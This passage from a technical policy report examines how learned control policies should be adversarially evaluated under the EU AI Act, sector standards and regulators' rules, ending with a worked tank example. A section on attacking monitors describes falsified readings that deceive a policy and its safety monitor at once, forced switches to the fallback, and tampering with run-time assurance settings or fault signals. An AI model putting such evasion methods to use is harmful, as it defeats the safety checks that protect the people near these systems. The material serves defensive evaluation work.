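A supplier therefore can't avoid the duty just by advertising a grid controller as a way to reduce energy losses if a malfunction could cut power to a hospital. The tank is a harder case because the exception for dangerous failures mentions health and safety but not property. If an overflow would only ruin an empty basement, the supplier could argue that the controller is mere automation.

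Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a grid controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. It is less clear whether retraining counts as a significant change, but a retrained policy needs new tests either way.

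### European standards that are not ready

The Act leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier who follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary but is usually the easiest way to show compliance.

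The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows that they had published a standard on quality management under the Act by July 2026. Those on risk management and cybersecurity were still in development.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), is the most relevant to adversarial evaluation. It has clauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running adversarial tests, stating assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing, and acceptance criteria. A supplier who can't reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another and justify the choice in the technical documentation.

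The clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with the clause on red-team testing and the start of the documentation requirements, so it is unlikely to set separate numerical criteria for insulin pumps, power grids and chemical plants.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This works well for an image classifier but less well for a controller, in three ways:

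- An adversarial policy doesn't perturb anything. It produces unusual but genuine observations through its own actions.
- A false reading can do harm without a large change of behaviour. The 1 cm error that flooded the tank delayed the valve by only one second.
- An attacker who plans ahead may begin with a step that does no visible harm. In the two-decision example earlier, the attack that ended in a flood cost the policy nothing at its first step.

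A careful evaluator could solve the last two problems by reading "behaviour" as behaviour over a whole episode, but a supplier in a hurry could take it to mean a single action and test the wrong thing.

The draft is also late. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the target date for that stage, and lists publication for 12 January 2027. The Commission would review it after that.

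The robustness standard is much further behind. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on a separate part about robustness in its project record *AI trustworthiness framework*. That is less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The earlier plan, in a DIN record from May 2025, combined accuracy and robustness in one part. Suppliers may therefore have an agreed method for deliberate attacks before they have one for broken sensors, dim light or other accidental disturbances.

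Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. This could let a supplier comply through ordinary software security, without testing for adversarial inputs. The recitals reduce that risk by limiting the presumption to requirements covered by the supplier's formal declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. How well this limit works will depend on how closely anyone checks the declaration.

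The amended Act comes closest to addressing reinforcement learning in a list of codes for *notified bodies*, the organisations that governments authorise to assess products. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment". The codes determine which kinds of system a notified body may assess, so they should at least help to prevent assessors who know only image recognition from assessing reinforcement learning systems. They don't cover how to carry out the assessment.

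### International standards and NIST

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties instead of searching for failures.

Part 2 does address sequential decisions. One property it covers is reachability, meaning whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in its environment, such as those in which the tank overflows. But users of the standard must choose the size of the disturbance themselves, and the proofs have the limits described in the previous section.

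The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guide is voluntary and sets no thresholds. It is useful for writing a threat model because it gives the supplier, the evaluator and the customer a common vocabulary.

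NIST divides its taxonomy between predictive and generative AI, and a control policy doesn't fit neatly into either category. A falsified reading from a level sensor is an *evasion attack* in NIST's terms. But the taxonomy isn't organized around episodes, so an evaluator has to add when the interventions occur and how the run ends.

### Cars and aircraft under the EU Act

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft. Only a few provisions of the amended Act, such as those on classification and real-world testing, apply to high-risk systems in these products. The Act's other requirements have to be introduced through the laws that already govern each sector.

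The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules. The 2026 regulation extended this duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law. It also moved machinery to the same sectoral system, but with stronger wording. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

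On paper, the law therefore requires more of a factory robot than of an autopilot, because aviation rule-makers can take a requirement into account and conclude that existing rules are good enough. That might be true for many aviation systems, since aviation regulators already demand far more evidence before approval than regulators in most industries do. It is less plausible for neural networks, because the existing rules were not written to detect the ways they fail.

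### Driving

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The manufacturer looks for dangerous scenarios, tries to reduce the number of unknown ones, and sets its own target for the remaining risk. The search for rare failures described earlier fits this process. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, such as falsified sensor readings. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for safety-related components that use AI.

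UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for the manufacturer of an autonomous product to present a structured argument that the product is safe. By design, it sets no pass mark for driving performance. All three documents are voluntary.

Binding rules on driving do contain numbers. UN Regulation No. 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and manufacturers need approval under it, or under equivalent national rules, in the countries that apply it. One requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in front. If the gap is closing at a speed v, and the time left until a collision when the vehicle enters the lane is more than

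v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

the system must avoid the collision, provided that the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for long enough. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The system has to cope with a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but a collision with one that cuts in 11 metres ahead doesn't break this particular rule.

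This is close to what an adversarial evaluation needs, because it defines a failure, separates crashes the system should have avoided from those it could not, and covers a manoeuvre over time instead of a single decision. An evaluator could train an attacker to search the permitted cut-ins for one that causes a crash. The regulation doesn't require such a search, and approval tests on a track cover only a small sample of the possibilities.

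The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative safety criterion, but allows the manufacturer to use another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this criterion takes 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three, which is about 3,400 years of driving for one car. A manufacturer will therefore have to rely on simulation.

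The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires its safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This qualitative standard is easy to explain to the public, and it gives evaluators a way to set aside crashes that no competent driver could have avoided.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, intended to bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation.

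SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been jointly developing a process for approving aircraft products that contain AI (ARP6983/ED-324). The drafts concentrate on supervised learning with models that do not change once in service.

These restrictions are understandable. An engineer can compare a supervised model's answers with known correct ones and check whether its data cover the intended conditions. Both checks are harder for a policy trained by trial and error, because there is no list of correct actions and the data it learned from depended on its own earlier behaviour. Still, anyone seeking approval for such a policy in an aircraft will have to agree much of the method with the regulator case by case.

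The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in operation, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. A frozen reinforcement learning policy counts as learned AI, however it was trained. This distinction is sensible for testing, because results for a fixed policy stay valid until someone changes it. But the policy may still fail in rare states that neither training nor testing reached. The roadmap is a plan for future work and imposes no duties on manufacturers.

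### Medicine

Article 15 of the EU AI Act can apply directly to a learned insulin controller, because medical devices are still covered by the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission may limit those duties where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will do so. Whether a device maker must test against adversarial inputs may therefore depend on which protections the Commission considers equivalent.

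The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on guidance, which is formally non-binding. But most AI-enabled medical devices need FDA authorisation before sale, so a manufacturer who ignores the guidance can expect questions. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on these devices lists threats that a manufacturer should consider, including model evasion and data poisoning. It doesn't specify which attacks to test, how strong they should be, or what result counts as a pass.

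Separate guidance lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, along with the method for testing them and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts this *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For a reinforcement learning policy, the testing method matters most, because rechecking only average glucose control could miss a new weakness.

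FDA regulations do set binding accuracy limits for one part of the system, the continuous glucose monitor meant to feed automated dosing. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for instance, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value. An evaluator could use these limits to set a realistic budget for accidental sensor error.

### Weapons and power grids

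The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs the US military's development and use of autonomous weapons. It requires testing to show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This is closer to an adaptive attack than anything in the civilian rules described here, because the opponent responds to the system and the test covers the whole operation instead of single inputs.

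But the directive specifies neither a failure rate nor how much effort testers must put into playing the adversary. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a policy that defends a military network.

The binding rules for power grids mostly concern the grid rather than the software that runs it. Reliability standards in the United States and operating rules in the EU require operators to keep voltages and power flows within limits, even after the loss of a single major component. Separate cybersecurity rules include controls on access to important systems. All of these requirements apply equally to hand-written and trained controllers.

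These limits make good failure properties because they are numerical, concern physical harm, and can be checked by anyone in a simulator. The list of disturbances is weaker, because losing one power line is a different test from an intruder falsifying the readings from many meters at once. A learned controller could handle the loss of every line in turn and still fail under the attack on voltage measurements described earlier.

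### Flexibility, or a duty nobody can check

Leaving numbers out of Article 15 may be sensible. A perturbation budget of 0.05 can be trivial for one sensor and very large for another, and a failure rate that is acceptable for a warehouse robot would be far too high for an insulin pump. Numbers and named attacks also go out of date. If the law had required every supplier's policy to withstand the best attack of 2020, some policies would have passed and then failed against attacks published a year later. Suppliers could also train a policy to resist only the official attack.

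The objection to "appropriate" is that an inspector cannot measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and in how their legal terms relate to machine learning research. Suppose two suppliers of tank controllers both promise that the tank will overflow in fewer than 1% of hours under disturbance. One tests with random errors of 1 cm and passes. The other trains hundreds of attackers with a budget of 2 cm, finds overflows in 5% of hours, and reports a failure. The second controller may well be safer, even though only the first passed its supplier's test.

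The objection is the stronger argument for now, though a number alone wouldn't fix the problem. Both suppliers in the example used the same threshold but differed in the attacker's budget and in how hard they searched, and Article 15 specifies neither. The UN rule on cut-ins works because it specifies both the disturbance and the required outcome. The European standards could do something similar for each sector without putting numbers in the Act. Until those standards exist, a statement that a policy complies with Article 15 will give little information about its worst case.

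The table gives the edition to which each answer applies, because several of these texts are drafts or under revision.

| Text | Binding? | Names adversarial testing? | Numerical threshold? | Sequential decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (as amended in 2026) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Names adversarial examples, but no specific test | No | Only feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
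| prEN 18282 (draft, May 2026) | No | Yes | Has acceptance criteria, probably without numbers for each sector | Definition suits single inputs better |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | No | Uses proofs instead of attacks | No | Yes, through reachability |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | No | Classifies attacks | No | Not its main subject |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No | No, excludes cybersecurity | Manufacturer sets the target | Yes, through driving scenarios |
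| UL 4600 (2023) | No | No fixed test | No | Yes, for the whole product |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes, for approval where it applies | No | Yes, for cut-ins | Yes, for manoeuvres |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | No fixed attack test | Indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Yes, for driving as a whole |
| EASA concept paper (2024) | No | No fixed attack test | No | Leaves reinforcement learning for later |
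| ARP6983/ED-324 (drafts) | No | No fixed attack test | No | Concentrates on supervised learning |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | No | No | No | Separates fixed from changing systems |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | No | Names model evasion as a threat | No | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, on the US military | Requires tests against adaptive adversaries | No | Yes, for whole operations |
| US and EU grid operating rules | Yes, on operators | No | Yes, for the state of the grid | Judge the grid, not the policy |

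## What a deployment standard would have to specify

A sufficient standard has to remove the choices that let a supplier get a better result without a better policy. It needs a requirement for each step of the evaluation that someone other than the supplier can check:

- *Threat model and failure property.* Before testing starts, the supplier states the attacker's channels, access, budget in physical units and number of interventions, and defines the failure. The operator signs the statement.
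- *Minimum effort.* The search uses several kinds of attack and at least two algorithms to train the attackers. It may stop only when doubling the number of attackers no longer makes the worst result much worse. The standard can also set a minimum number. For example, 299 random settings have a 95% chance of including one that works, even if only 1% of all settings do.
- *The exact policy.* The attackers train against the weights that will go into service, with every filter, alarm and fallback in place.
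- *Held-out attackers.* People who did not build the policy train new attackers after the supplier has frozen it.
- *Tail-sensitive scores.* The verdict depends on how often the strongest attack causes the failure, in the conditions that suit that attack best.
- *Training seeds.* The supplier trains several policies and reports the results for all of them. If nine out of ten fail, the next retraining will probably produce a worse policy than the tenth.
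- *Simulator.* Besides hardware tests, the supplier runs the present controller in the simulator and compares its failures with its real record.
- *Disclosure.* The evaluator sees everything, including the attacks that failed. The public report can leave out working attacks until operators have repaired their systems.

### Setting the acceptable level

Bissey and colleagues don't propose a pass mark for adversarial evaluation. The right mark depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, which test results can't determine. The supplier has an interest in a lenient mark, and the evaluator has no authority to accept risks for others, so a regulator should set it. If there is no regulator, the operator should set it together with the people a failure would harm.

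One option is to require the policy to be at least as safe as the present human or automated controller. The argument for this is that rejecting the policy leaves the old controller and its risks in place. But the old controller's failure rate may be uncertain. If it let the tank overflow four times in 80,000 hours, its true rate could be anywhere from one overflow in 73,000 hours to one in 7,800. Its record is also weak evidence of how it would perform under attack, so the comparison has to test each controller against attackers tuned to it. The comparison also has to account for the fact that all copies of a policy share the same weaknesses, unlike human operators.

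An absolute limit on the failure rate treats all suppliers alike and works for tasks that nobody has automated before. It also protects people from a bad policy that would pass only because its predecessor was worse. However, the failure rate depends on how often attackers will strike, which nobody knows. The standard can avoid this problem by limiting the failure rate *given* an attack, but then nobody can tell from the limit how many failures to expect in a year.

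A limit on the worst consequence requires no probability estimates, so it suits deliberate attacks best. Engineers can often enforce it outside the policy, with a basin under the tank or a cap on the insulin dose. But such limits can reduce the policy's benefits, and for a car at motorway speed there may be no limit that prevents a death.

These options work best together. The comparison suits ordinary failures, the conditional rate suits attacks within the threat model, and the limit on consequences covers attacks nobody foresaw.

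### The safety case

A *safety case* connects the test results to the claim that the system is safe enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The University of York's AMLAS method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

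*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Because a policy generates its own data, the paper replaces AMLAS's fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.

One example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

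| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The targeted trials broke two requirements, and Imrie and colleagues rightly recommend returning to the planning stage, but the tests should have been stricter. The 60.8% result meets the 60% requirement only as a point estimate. With 500 trials, the true rate could easily be 57%, and the difference from the targeted trials could be due to chance. The second requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the tests compare the average with that limit. An average of 15.51 steps can include many missions well over 20.

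None of these tests includes an attacker. Adversarial evaluation would add a threat model to the scope of the safety case, held-out attackers to the verification stage, and attacks on the complete system to the deployment stage. A successful attack refutes the claim that the policy is safe within the budget. A failed search for attacks supports the claim only if the search was good enough, so the safety case has to argue separately that it was, with evidence such as the settings tried and the checks for hidden gradients.

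### Monitors and fallback controllers

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor checks the policy while the system operates and switches control to a simpler *fallback controller* before the system reaches a dangerous state. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the neural network. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), run-time assurance is the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term.

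*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such a system on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. As long as the turn would keep the aircraft well within its limits, the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre, and it can take over completely.

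In September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break the altitude, position and acceleration limits that protective software was meant to enforce. The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights. It stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because its actuators behaved in more complex ways than the software's model assumed. The formal guarantee applies only to that model. Because a human flew the aircraft, the tests are evidence about the protective software but not about a learned policy.

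In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested learned policies on real quadcopters that imitated spacecraft. They trained the policies with PPO and ran them with a safety filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. They report that the policies and the filter handled real disturbances.

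*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safety mechanisms for the neural networks that control cooling in Google's data centres. The local control system checks every command against its own limits. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. Google reports energy savings of about 30%, even though it deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range. The account doesn't describe the networks as reinforcement learning or report any attacks on the safety mechanisms.

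A monitor should predict the failure itself, not just detect unfamiliar inputs. Bissey and colleagues found that attacks on one policy were more likely to succeed in situations it had rarely encountered, so unfamiliarity is a useful warning. But *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) points out that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to a safety violation. The monitor also has to be simple enough to verify. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020), a presentation on aircraft taxiing, questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network.

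### Attacking the monitor and the switch

The F-16 pilot attacked the limits through the controls, but an attacker who falsifies sensor readings may mislead both the policy and the monitor. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, reading 150 cm and 200 cm. If the attacker could have altered either one, a monitor that receives only these two readings can't determine whether the tank is about to overflow.

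*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that if an attacker controls enough channels, a safe run and an unsafe run can produce identical measurements. No detection algorithm can tell such runs apart from those measurements alone, so every monitor that relies on those channels must either miss some dangers or interrupt some safe runs. Adding sensors that the attacker can't reach helps. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports that a filter designed to handle false readings kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

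The attacker may also want the fallback to take over. Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who can push the system to the monitor's threshold controls the switch to the fallback. The evaluator should therefore train some attackers to force a takeover and check whether the fallback can run the system safely for as long as the attack might last.

The settings of a safety system also need protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test of a neural network controller in which the safety pilot and the engineer can switch off the run time assurance or adjust its parameters. The run time assurance module also sends a fault signal if it can't provide protection. An evaluator should find out what happens if someone changes those parameters or blocks that signal.

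A monitor trained on known attacks can miss new ones. Xiong and colleagues built a learned detector and backup policy that reduced the number of unsafe states their attacks found by at least 22.93% on every task. They give no guarantee, partly because the detector had learned only from attacks they had already found. Some states were also beyond recovery, so switching to the backup there would have been too late.

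### Independent evaluators and new evaluations

An evaluator needs the policy's weights, the simulator, the training records, the results for rejected policies and the complete system. Past failures in the training records can direct the search for new ones, as they did for Uesato and colleagues. A supplier can keep the weights on its own computers if the evaluator can run any attack there without showing it to the developers first. A separate team within the supplier's company is better than none, but for a high-stakes system the evaluator's pay and future work shouldn't depend on a favourable verdict.

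The approval applies only to the system that the evaluator tested, in the stated operating domain. The standard should therefore list the changes that require new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, however brief | All tests of the policy, with new held-out attackers |
| New or recalibrated sensors | The choice of budgets and all observation attacks |
| Different operating domain | Failure rates, simulator checks and attacks in the new conditions |
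| Newly published attack | That attack, tuned to the policy |
| New monitor or fallback | Attacks on the complete system |

A new attack is the hardest case because the operator has changed nothing and may not hear of it. The standard should make the supplier responsible for following the research and should set a deadline for retesting. If the attack looks serious, the operator can use the fallback controller in the meantime.

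### A release decision for the tank

This example uses invented numbers. Under the current controller, the tank has overflowed four times in 80,000 hours, and the operator is considering replacing it with a PPO policy. The attacker knows the policy's weights and can falsify the level reading by up to 2 cm, 60 times an hour. Every attacked hour includes a surge of heavy inflow, because a real attacker could wait for one. The supply pipe has a mechanical cut-off that the attacker cannot tamper with.

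The operator sets three limits before the tests:

1. In ordinary conditions, the policy must be at least as safe as the present controller's record of one overflow in 20,000 hours. At most one overflow in 95,000 simulated hours would show this with 95% confidence.
2. Under attack, the tank must overflow in less than 1% of hours, also with 95% confidence. That allows at most 38 overflows in 5,000 attacked hours.
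3. No overflow may exceed 500 litres, the capacity of the basin under the tank, even if the attacker ignores the 2 cm budget.

To check the simulator, the evaluator runs the present controller in it for 95,000 hours. The simulated tank overflows five times, compared with the 4.75 overflows expected from the controller's real record. With so few overflows, this comparison would reveal only a large error. The engineers therefore also reproduce 40 surges on the real tank, with an imaginary brim well below the real one. The water rises as much as 1 cm higher than in the simulator, so they lower the simulated brim by 1 cm and use that setting for all the policy tests.

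The supplier trains ten policies, tests each against 300 attackers and submits the best one. In a new set of 5,000 attacked hours, the strongest of the 300 attackers causes 32 overflows, which is within the limit. But the other nine policies had between 60 and 900 overflows, so the evaluator suspects that the submitted policy did well by luck.

The evaluator then trains 200 held-out attackers whose inputs include the number of false readings they have left. One of them saves its false readings for the surge and causes 230 overflows (a rate of 4.6%). Most of the supplier's attackers had used up theirs before the surge began. The policy fails, so the evaluator returns it to the supplier.

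The supplier retrains the policy to keep the water lower and adds a monitor that closes the valve when a separate float rises. The attacker can't reach this float. Because retraining changed the weights, all the tests start again with new attackers.

| Test | Limit | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflows in 95,000 ordinary hours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overflows in 5,000 hours, supplier's strongest attacker | 38 | 32 | 12 |
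| Overflows in 5,000 hours, strongest held-out attacker | 38 | 230 | 21 |
| Largest overflow, unlimited budget | 500 litres | 260 litres | 240 litres |

The evaluator also trains attackers to trigger the monitor, and the best one succeeds in 31% of attacked hours. The fallback then keeps the tank half full, which the building can tolerate for a day. The operator accepts this, provided that repeated takeovers raise an alarm.

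The second policy passes, and the operator approves it for this tank, with these sensors and for surges no stronger than those in the test. The 21 overflows give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the overflow rate under the strongest attacker found. A better attacker might cause more overflows, but the cut-off should still keep each one within the basin.

### Cost, training to the test, and delay

Testing a small policy in a fast simulator takes little computing, as the search by Andam and colleagues showed. Skilled evaluators, hardware tests and a good simulator cost more than the computing, and the expense could exclude small suppliers. The requirements should therefore depend on the possible harm. If a fence or a basin reliably makes every failure harmless, most of the search for attackers is unnecessary. Regulators could also fund shared simulators for common tasks.

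Suppliers will train their policies to pass the test. That is welcome if the policies also become robust to other attacks, and held-out attackers help to check whether they have. But suppliers learn something about the test from every verdict, and each new attempt is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck. If an unsafe policy has a 10% chance of passing, a supplier who submits five equally unsafe policies has a 41% chance that at least one passes. The standard should count earlier attempts and require a longer search after each failure.

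The objection about delay is the most serious, because the present controller may be causing harm while the tests continue. Suppose 1,000 tanks each overflow once in 20,000 hours, which makes 438 overflows a year. If a new policy would halve that number, a six-week evaluation would allow about 25 overflows that the policy would have prevented. But if all the tanks ran the same vulnerable policy, one attack could flood all 1,000. Counting only the number of floods, the delay is worthwhile if the evaluation reduces the chance of such an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points.

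A standard can reduce the losses from delay by allowing a limited release. The operator might install the policy in 20 tanks, behind a monitor that has already passed its tests, while the evaluator continues the search. An attack would then flood at most 20 tanks, and the operator would collect real data to compare with the simulator.
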